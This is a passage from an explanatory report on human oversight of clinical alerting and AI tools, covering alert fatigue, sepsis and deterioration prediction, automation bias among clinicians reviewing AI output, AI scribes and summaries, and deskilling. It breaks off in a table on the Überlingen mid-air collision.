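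Doctors describe both processes in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Some no longer noticed certain alerts, which had become "part of the furniture". Others recognised an alert from its title or colours and closed it without reading the rest. Others did read the alerts and found it tiring to work out what to do. Some doctors became more careful after making a mistake, then slipped back into their old habits. Warning staff to pay more attention may therefore have only a brief effect.

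Distrust is a third possible cause. Human-factors research has long established that false alarms make people less responsive because they learn that the alarm is unreliable. This could happen even to someone who has plenty of time and has seen only a few alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that patients wear on the ward, found 48 studies of alerting. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Frequent false alarms led some nurses to ignore alarms, including ones that could have indicated a real decline, and in some cases staff deliberately switched the alarms off.

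### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

Hospitals often judge alerts by their override rate because the software records it automatically. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about potentially harmful drug combinations. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts on average, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

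Such a high average could reflect very good practice or very bad practice. Suppose two wards each receive the 114 alerts from the earlier example, and staff on both override 98 of them, or 86%. On the first ward, staff check every alert, dismiss the 98 false alarms and treat the 16 sick patients. On the second, staff are worn out and pick 16 alerts to follow more or less at random. Only about two of those alerts will be right, so staff overlook about 14 patients who needed help.

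To tell the wards apart, someone has to judge whether each override was appropriate. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the average override rate is a very poor measure of safety. Only five of the 44 studies examined patient outcomes. The reasons clinicians entered did not help much either. One of the most common was "will monitor", which a clinician could enter because they had a careful plan or just because it was the quickest way to close the window.

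Researchers who study alert fatigue rarely define it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

Ray and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians wrongly overrode drug-interaction alerts more often than any other type, although these alerts did not have the highest override rate overall. General fatigue should affect all types of alert about equally, so it is more likely that the clinicians underestimated this particular risk or that the alerts presented it badly. If so, cutting the number of alerts would be the wrong remedy and might remove warnings that patients need. Making the severity of the interaction clearer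 would be better.

One proposal is to measure alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet. To use it, clinicians would have to review a sample of responses, and the hospital would need figures from before its staff became fatigued. A hospital that adds an AI tool to software already producing thousands of alerts may have no such baseline, but it can still record how staff respond during the first weeks and compare later responses with those.

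An alert can be useful even if it is quickly dismissed, so the override rate alone can understate how useful alerts are. Some of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed valued alerts that they overrode within moments, because a glance was enough to make them reconsider the prescription.

### Ground-proximity warnings

Aviation reduced a similar problem by improving the data its warning systems used. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, and the FAA soon required large airliners to carry ground-proximity warning systems. The first systems relied on a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below. They sounded if, for example, the aircraft was descending too fast for its height or the ground below was rising too quickly.

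With this design, a normal approach over a hill could set off a false alarm, while a steep mountain ahead might not trigger a warning until it was too late. False alarms made some crews and airlines, including Air Inter, sceptical of the warnings. In 1983 an Avianca Boeing 747 hit hills near Madrid after its crew failed to respond effectively to the warning, and 181 people died.

Even so, US crews crashed into the ground much less often after the FAA introduced the requirement. An alarm that is often wrong can still be worth having if people keep responding to it. An unnecessary climb takes a few minutes, while a missed warning can kill everyone aboard. Frequent false alarms are harder to justify in a hospital, because each one takes time from other patients.

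In the 1990s, engineers led by Don Bateman, who had developed the original system, added a stored map of the world's terrain. The newer system compares the aircraft's position and path with the ground ahead and can warn the crew up to about a minute before a collision. The older one could not look ahead, so when an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew towards a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, its warning sounded only about 12 seconds before impact. The FAA later required the look-ahead system on most turbine-powered airliners, with a deadline of 2005 for existing aircraft.

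The map reduced both false alarms and late warnings. Moving a threshold cannot do that, because it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A hospital with too many false alarms can therefore either accept more missed cases or find information its current tool does not use.

Making warnings more accurate does not guarantee that people will believe them. In 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia received a terrain warning 38 seconds before it hit Mount Salak, killing all 45 people aboard. The captain had switched the warning off, and investigators concluded that he assumed the terrain database was at fault.

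It is also easier to predict that a plane will hit a mountain than that a patient will get worse, because mountains are fixed and mapped, while a patient's condition can change within hours. Pilots train for one immediate response to the warning, which is to climb. The right response to a patient alert might be a blood test, a new drug or nothing at all.

### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics can save lives, so hospitals have good reason to look for it early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a sepsis prediction model into its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers tested it on a large scale.

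Researchers at the University of Michigan published such a test in 2021, covering 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of them with sepsis. At the threshold they examined, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. It produced alerts for 18% of the stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, close to the 13% that the formula gives. Epic objected that the test left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model.

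Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' records, and made the model less dependent on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. The last change matters because a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. An alert that follows the order may count as a success in an accuracy test, but it gives the doctor no new information. Local training can improve accuracy, but false alarms will remain a problem because sepsis is uncommon on most wards.

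Accuracy on old records cannot show whether alerts help patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) found nine studies that had put an AI tool into live use for adult medical patients and compared the results with ordinary care or an earlier period. Four of the nine were on sepsis. Care generally improved, for example through faster antibiotics. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised. Only one of the nine was a randomised trial with deaths as its main outcome, and the benefit in that trial was concentrated in patients whom the algorithm had classed as high-risk.

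In two of the nine, the alerts did not depend only on the doctor at the bedside. One was a 2022 trial by Tarabichi's group, in which 598 emergency patients with sepsis received standard care, either alone or with a flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The typical time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). It isn't clear from the trial how much of the effect came from the flag and how much from the message, but the message went to someone who could do something about late antibiotics.

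In the other, a 2020 study by Escobar's group, specialist nurses working remotely reviewed a score for deterioration, meaning a serious decline from any cause, for patients in 19 hospitals. Among patients who reached the alert level, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower than at hospitals that had not yet introduced the system.

Having nurses review alerts before the ward sees them works like adding a second test. Suppose the nurses check the 114 alerts from the earlier example, rule out four-fifths of the false alarms and mistakenly discard one true alert. The ward then receives 15 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so 43% are correct instead of 14%. All 114 alerts still have to be checked, but the work has moved from the ward to nurses who have time for it, and the hospital has to pay them.

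Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on who gets an alert and what they do about it as on the model's accuracy. This is plausible, but the conclusion comes from comparing different tools in different hospitals. A direct test would send the same alerts to different groups of staff and compare the results.

### Who receives the alert

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Inha University Hospital in South Korea added an AI score to the patient record in 2023, beside the existing scores. The model estimates the risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours from four routine measurements, including heart rate and blood pressure. Staff could decide whether to act on the score. This was a retrofit, because the hospital did not change its staffing or protocols.

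Of 35,627 ward admissions, 2,906 triggered an alert, and staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 48.4% of those cases. Many of the remaining patients may have needed no change in care, since only about 1.6% of all patients with an alert had a cardiac arrest on the ward.

Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of patients whose alerts led to action and in 2.07% of the others, and a similar gap remained after adjustment for age, department and other factors. But the groups depended on whether staff responded, so a patient who had a cardiac arrest before anyone could respond might have counted as a case without action. That would make responding look more effective than it was. On the other hand, the patients whose staff responded had higher risk scores at the time of the alert. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the tool.

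The hospital's rapid response team, specialists who assess ward patients before they become critically ill, reviewed the alerts and advised the ward staff. The team worked from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, about a third of the hours in a week, but the software sent alerts at any time. Park and colleagues found that cardiac arrests and deaths were ten times as common when staff acted 20 to 24 hours after an alert as when they acted within four hours. Other differences between patients may explain part of that gap, but a hospital that adds round-the-clock alerts should at least decide who will answer them at night.

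RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, changed who receives alerts when it introduced the Epic Deterioration Index, an AI score from 0 to 100. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that a committee first checked how often the alerts appeared and whether they concerned the right patients, and adjusted the system because it was too sensitive. The committee then decided to send the most serious alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the doctor in charge, to avoid adding to their work and delaying care. Team members get a text message that includes the main reason for the alert.

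The hospital group tried this at its main hospital from May 2023, then at three others with differently staffed teams, and extended it to the whole system in March 2024. The software now updates the score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026). A score above 60 triggers the message unless the patient is already in intensive care, is receiving comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert within the past six hours. These rules remove many of the repeats that Ancker's group linked to lower acceptance.

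In a 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, Thomas Nahass and colleagues compared high-risk patients before and after the programme's introduction, covering 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

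The index itself was probably not the main advantage, since in testing it has predicted deterioration less accurately than the National Early Warning Score, which doesn't use AI. But roughly one in five patients above the threshold died, so serious illness was very common in this group. A specialist sent to such a patient will seldom find the visit pointless, which should help the team keep responding.

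Some of the fall in deaths probably had other causes. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so part of the improvement came from differences between the patients in the two periods. Unrecorded differences could account for more. RWJBarnabas was still installing Epic's record system in its hospitals, with completion due in October 2024, so other parts of the work may have changed at about the same time. Deaths in hospital can also fall if more dying patients go to a hospice.

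The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The adjusted result is equivalent to about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, while stays with an activation rose by about 12 per 100. If the additional activations alone had prevented those deaths, roughly one in four would have saved a life, which seems too high, though the alerts may also have brought forward visits that would have happened anyway. The researchers credited a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, told Rutgers Health that the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

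Other studies have used comparisons that could separate some of these causes. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study at The Mount Sinai Hospital in New York in which researchers calculated alerts for two groups of patients but sent them to staff for only one. Both groups were in hospital under the same general conditions, although the researchers did not assign patients at random. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compared patients just below and just above the alert threshold on four wards with the same Epic index. These patients are much like each other, but only those above the threshold trigger the alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at that point is probably due to the alert and the response to it.

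RWJBarnabas now plans to look for patients whose scores are rising quickly but have not yet reached the threshold. Earlier warnings could give the rapid response team more time to help. But patients below the threshold are less likely to be in real danger, so a larger share of the alerts will be false alarms. The team could end up with the same overload that the hospitals had tried to spare the ward staff.

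## How well do people catch an AI's errors by reviewing its output?

People who review an AI's finished work often accept too much of it. In several experiments, clinicians failed to correct half or more of the wrong answers an AI gave them. Reviewing can still improve the work overall if the AI is right often enough and the reviewer has time to check its answers.

When an organisation adds AI to an existing workflow, the person who used to write the letter or make the diagnosis becomes a reviewer. AHRQ describes this change in medicine and points out that it relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Organisations that add AI this way usually set aside no time for reviewing. Clinicians may also check less carefully because they want the relief the tool was meant to provide.

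### How checking time affects savings and errors

Two formulas describe the trade-off:

time saved = drafting time − checking time − rework

errors passed on = the AI's error rate × the share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose a clerk takes 10 minutes to write a letter. An AI drafts it in seconds, but 5% of its drafts contain a serious error, and each error the clerk finds takes 10 minutes to fix. The miss rates below are invented, and assume that the clerk misses fewer errors when spending longer on each letter.

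| Checking time per letter | Errors missed | Average rework per letter | Apparent time saved per letter | Errors passed on per 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 20% | 0.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 0.25 minutes | 6.75 minutes | 2.5 |
| 1 minute | 80% | 0.1 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 4 |

Cutting the check from six minutes to one minute more than doubles the apparent time saving but quadruples the errors passed on. Clerks also do less rework because they find fewer errors. A manager who tracked only time and corrections would think the tool was getting better.

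Whether the quick check is worthwhile depends on how long an error takes to fix. If a colleague later spends half an hour fixing each one, the one-minute check is still the better choice. If each fix takes five hours, the six-minute check saves 0.6 minutes per letter overall, while the one-minute check loses about three minutes. If the clerk used to send out two wrong letters in every 100, reviewing has to catch at least 60% of the AI's errors to keep the number of wrong letters from rising.

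In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine eye doctors at an Indian hospital group as they answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI draft. Writing an answer from scratch took 52.0 seconds on average, and working from a draft took 27.9. But the doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took an average of 50.2 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch. The saving therefore came from the drafts they left alone. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each of those, enough to read a 60-word answer once but not to look anything up.

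One reading was usually enough because most of the drafts were good. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. Some drafts needed an expert to correct them. One wrongly told patients that surgeons do not use a needle in the eye, and another told them to fast for six hours when two hours was enough.

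The doctors also left smaller disagreements uncorrected. One would have advised waiting two weeks before washing the hair, but he kept the draft's advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues did not plant errors in the drafts, so their study cannot show what share of errors the doctors missed.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

Experiments on automation bias measure how well people catch errors by giving them advice that researchers know is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch's group in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category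 for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These results may not carry over to a clinic. No patient depended on the answers, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of AI systems in clinical use. The high error rate could make the danger look larger than it is, but it could also have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be of a tool that seldom fails. The higher figures also include help from correct suggestions, so they do not show how radiologists would have done alone.

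People can also miss something because the AI doesn't flag it. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast-screening programme each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The drop is large, though the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. The readers apparently searched differently when they expected a prompt.

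In one trial, lung pathologists made diagnoses both with and without AI, which allows a better estimate of how much harm the AI itself causes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses, an error rate of 2.3%. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of those cases and gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93. With a miss rate of 78%, 1.8% of the AI-assisted diagnoses contained an AI error that the reviewer did not correct.

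But in 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong in line with the AI's answer, while 477 changed from wrong to right, so the AI clearly helped overall. Its wrong answers were still persuasive. The pathologists were right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 cases, and in 12 of those they switched to the AI's wrong answer.

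Reviewers can miss many errors because the cases are difficult, as well as because they trust the AI too much. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, counted only errors that were unlikely to have happened without the AI, and found them about 7% of the time. The participants were generally reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, even when the suggestion was correct. Reviewers who see only a finished draft have no first assessment of their own, so they might well miss more errors. Time pressure did not make the errors attributed to the AI more frequent in the experiment, but there may have been too few of them to detect a difference. It did seem to make them more severe.

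Studies of other clinical tasks have found similar results. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested clinicians diagnosing autism with AI help, and *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* tested a group of mostly nurses.

| Reviewers | What the AI got wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists | Suggested the wrong category for 12 of 40 mammograms | Chose a wrong category 55% to 80% of the time, depending on experience |
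| 10 breast-screening readers | Failed to flag some cancers | Typically missed 61%, compared with 29% without AI |
| Lung pathologists | Gave 120 wrong diagnoses | Final diagnosis wrong in 78% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | Suggested the wrong diagnosis | Wrong in 60%, compared with 37.5% when the AI was right |
| Mostly nurses | Gave wrong recommendations in short written cases | Accepted half |

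These percentages measure different things, so their average would mean little. Clinicians also don't always defer to AI. The nurses' study contrasts its result with an experiment on 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and relied on it more when it was correct. They were specialists working on a familiar task, which may have made it easier to trust their own judgement.

### What makes an error easier to catch

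Training people to use AI does not seem to be enough for them to catch its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. In three of the cases, researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions given to one group, and that group reasoned significantly less accurately. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it.

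The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. Organisations can reduce that extra work by making a draft as easy to reject as to approve.

The form of the output probably matters too. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of procedures when software marked possible growths on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it. A doctor can check a mark by looking at that spot. By contrast, 50 doctors working through complex written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors must have failed to use much of its good advice.

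Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a reviewer cannot easily tell when a better-informed adviser is right. This explanation fits both results, but the trial with GPT-4 did not test it, and the doctors may have asked the AI poor questions. Distrusting machines in particular may be the wrong remedy, because in another experiment doctors did about equally badly with wrong advice whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

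### Drafts of messages to patients

Many hospitals now use AI to draft replies to messages patients send through an online portal. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so staff had more text to look at.

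TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at New York University found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. Suppose the software drafts replies to 100 messages and staff answer 20 of them, saving 20 seconds each time, or 400 seconds in total. If staff spent five seconds glancing at each of the other 80 drafts, they would use up all the time saved. The hospital could avoid this with a small workflow change, having the software draft a reply only when a staff member asks for one, without needing better AI.

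Clinicians in real clinics also edit much more than the eye doctors did. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that these clinicians almost always edited a draft before sending it. The drafts tended to be longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves, and the time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Editing takes time, but it also suggests that these clinicians were reading what they sent.

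Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing AI drafts would need by comparing them with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. They tested three models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. Without adaptation, only 7% of an average draft's content matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 26% of that reply. Training the models on 144,000 past conversations made the drafts more concise and raised the share of matching content to 15%, but coverage fell to 16%.

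A clinician would need to make all those changes only if they wanted to send exactly the reply they would have written, and a different reply may be just as good. Seegmiller and colleagues also did not time anyone editing. They did find that the models were poor at asking patients for more information. Suppose a patient reports back pain, and the doctor would have asked whether it had spread to the legs. If the draft offers general advice instead, the doctor may approve it because every sentence is correct. Doctors used to decide whether to ask a question as they wrote the reply, and nothing in the draft prompts them to do so.

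### AI-written notes and summaries

An AI scribe records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the note for the clinician to check. Scribes are among the better-tested uses of AI in hospitals, with mostly favourable results. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. 24x7 reports that doctors using a scribe called Nabla spent nearly 10% less time on notes than the comparison group. Both scribes reduced doctors' self-reported workload, according to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* notes that the trial was short and covered one medical centre.

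In another randomised trial, at the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians started using AI scribes in three waves. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports less burnout and less time on notes. 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* adds that the scribes had little effect on professional fulfilment.

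The largest study suggests that AI scribes save clinicians a small amount of time. *The AI Scribe Reality Check* (Pennic, 2026) describes an analysis of 8,581 clinicians at five American health systems, 1,809 of whom had adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on notes for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, a saving of about 3% of that time. Their total time in the electronic health record fell by only 13.4 minutes, so they may have spent some of the saved time on other work in the record. TechTarget reports that clinicians who used a scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes on notes. The clinicians were not randomly assigned to use scribes, and those who expected to benefit may have been more likely to adopt one.

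Clinicians seem to gain more in well-being than in time. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The appeal of a new tool may explain some of the drop, since the study compared the same people before and after. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, told RheumNow that the modest time savings probably could not fully explain the fall in burnout that earlier studies had found. Clinicians may also be relieved not to have to type while a patient is talking, even if their day is no shorter.

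*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that, in simulated primary care visits, a scribe cut the share of the visit that clinicians spent on documentation from 36.3% to 11.2%. But some of the time went to reviewing and editing the note, and the visits were not significantly shorter overall. Pooled estimates of the effect differ in size. *Beyond Time Saved* cites an analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate fall in documentation workload, though most of the research was of low quality. The review of cognitive workload reports a smaller reduction in time, and the estimate is so uncertain that scribes might even add time.

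These time savings don't show whether clinicians catch the errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in the output of all six products it tested. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger test by Asgari's group, in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They judged that the AI had invented something in 1.47% of sentences, and that 44% of these inventions could affect diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was 3.45%.

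Errors this infrequent are difficult to check for. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and each note has 30 sentences. At the rates Asgari's group found, about nine of the day's 600 sentences would contain an invention, and about four of those would matter. The doctor has to read closely through dozens of correct sentences to find each one, and Bainbridge thought people could not sustain that kind of watching. To find an omission, the doctor has to remember what the patient said, so checking each note straight after the visit should work better than checking a batch in the evening.

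Doctors can't rely on memory to catch an error in a note if they never heard the correct version. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. Two AI scribes carried 55% and 60% of them into the note. For mistakes in translating the patient's words, the rates were 80% and 100%. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language would find that the note matched what the interpreter said. As with the UCSF overdose, the check relies on the same faulty information as the work being checked.

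AHRQ also points out that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. A clinician who approves notes instead of writing them might therefore recall less about the patient at the next visit. This effect is well known in general, but the scribe trials described here were not designed to measure it.

Summaries of a patient's whole record are harder to review than notes, because the reviewer may not have read the record. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation of a summary tool from Epic, the records supplier, at a group of seven hospitals. The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of a patient's notes. The researchers built an automatic detector that split each summary into statements and flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements as unsupported, or about seven per summary.

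The detector had agreed with doctors on 97% of statements in a test of only five summaries, so the true error rate could be noticeably different. Using few notes may also be reasonable if the rest are repetitive. Still, to check whether the summary left out something important, a doctor has to read the record, and then the summary has saved no time. Of the clinicians who answered a survey, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking. The rest seem to have recognized the need to check, though the survey does not establish whether they had time to do so.

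### Involving people before the AI has finished

Reviewing can also be dull, which makes it hard to do well for long. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they read students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first, so used them to update the assistant only once.

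Changes to the screen helped a little. The tutors liked being able to filter conversations and share them with each other, but they remained unsure whether their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software cannot fix this if the organisation does not act on what reviewers find. The study covered only eight tutors on one course, where a missed error did less harm than it would in a hospital.

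Another approach is to let people direct the AI while it works, instead of showing them a finished product. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, September 2026) compared several ways of building AI into the same professional task. In the experiment, 800 people, most of them not professional negotiators, prepared for a negotiation over delivering food to a refugee camp. They had 15 minutes to study 15 documents containing almost 7,000 words. They then answered questions about each side's aims, possible agreements and risks, using their notes but not the AI or the documents.

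| Condition | What participants had | Participants | Used the chatbot at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | The documents and a notepad | 181 | Not available |
| Chatbot | The same, plus a chatbot with access to the documents | 260 | 81.9% |
| Finished analysis | The chatbot, plus a complete AI analysis laid out in a standard structure for negotiators | 206 | 62.6% |
| Step-by-step analysis | The chatbot, plus the same structure, empty at first, which the AI filled in as the participant asked questions | 153 | 90.8% |

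Ma's group measured coverage, meaning the share of relevant points that each participant's answers included. Two experienced negotiators wrote the scoring criteria, and an AI model applied them after a check against the negotiators' own scoring. Having AI in any form raised coverage by 3.65 percentage points. The two versions with a standard structure scored 2.36 points higher than the plain chatbot. The step-by-step version scored 3.19 points higher than the finished analysis, but that difference could be due to chance.

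None of the AI versions made the preparation feel easier than working without AI. The finished analysis felt harder than the step-by-step version, with average effort ratings of 6.55 and 6.17 out of 7. Although the AI had already done most of the analysis, participants still had the documents to read as well as the AI's work. A retrofit that gives staff a finished draft on top of their usual material could have the same effect.

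The step-by-step version also changed what people asked for. Users of the plain chatbot mostly wanted help reading the documents, while people building the analysis themselves asked more about the other side's interests and possible deals. Few messages in any group questioned the AI's work; only 72 of 2,992 (2.4%) asked it to check, correct or support a claim. People could have checked claims against the documents themselves, so the true amount of checking was probably higher.

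The experiment measured coverage, not accuracy, and wrong statements did not lower the score, so it cannot show which version helps people catch errors. The AI had no detectable effect on how many risks people saw in their own proposals, which suggests that gains in coverage may not extend to critical judgement. The differences were small, and the final analysis included fewer than half of the 1,712 people who entered the study. Completion rates varied between the groups, so the people who remained in each may have differed in ways the researchers could not see.

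### Working without the AI afterwards

A reviewer needs enough skill to notice an error, and using AI regularly might weaken that skill. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń's group, which Sánchez describes in detail. It looked at colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors still did some colonoscopies without the software, and the researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced it.

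The 19 doctors were experienced. Before the AI software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of 6.0 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5), which remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

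This may not be a loss of skill, because the two groups of colonoscopies took place at different times and involved different patients. If doctors tended to use the software for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, the patients examined without it would have had fewer. Detection can also vary with the season or how busy a clinic is, and the study had no comparison group of centres that never used AI.

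Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may have got used to a prompt and searched less actively without one, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done, rather than become worse at recognising growths. A few reminders might be enough to change that habit, while a lost skill would need practice to rebuild. A change of habit is somewhat more plausible because three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose much ability.

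The drop also has to be weighed against the gain when the software is on, which was about 9 and 14 percentage points in detection in two randomised trials. With those gains and the Polish loss, a clinic would find more adenomas overall if it used the software in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. This is only a rough guide because the figures come from different countries and patients. An overall gain also would not help patients whose doctors work without the software because it has broken down or because they are at another hospital that doesn't have it.

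A stronger study would randomly assign some centres to start using the software later and test all the doctors without it at regular intervals. Asking them to find growths in the same set of recorded colonoscopies would remove the differences between patients. If their scores on the recordings stayed steady but they found fewer growths in the clinic, habit would be a better explanation than lost skill.

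## Who is responsible when a person and an AI share a decision?

Someone who reviews an AI's work may have to answer for an error they had little chance of catching. Adding AI to an existing workflow makes this more likely, because the organisation's rules were usually written when one person made the whole decision. A radiologist who reads a scan alone decides what it shows, acts on it and answers for the result. If the hospital adds an AI that also reads the scan, the hospital needs to settle separately who has to act, whose judgement prevails when the radiologist and the AI disagree, who maintains the system, and who is liable for harm.

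### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which followed fixed rules and was not AI. TCAS picks up signals from nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, issues an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one advisory is to climb and the other is to descend.

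*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute before two aircraft collided. They were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
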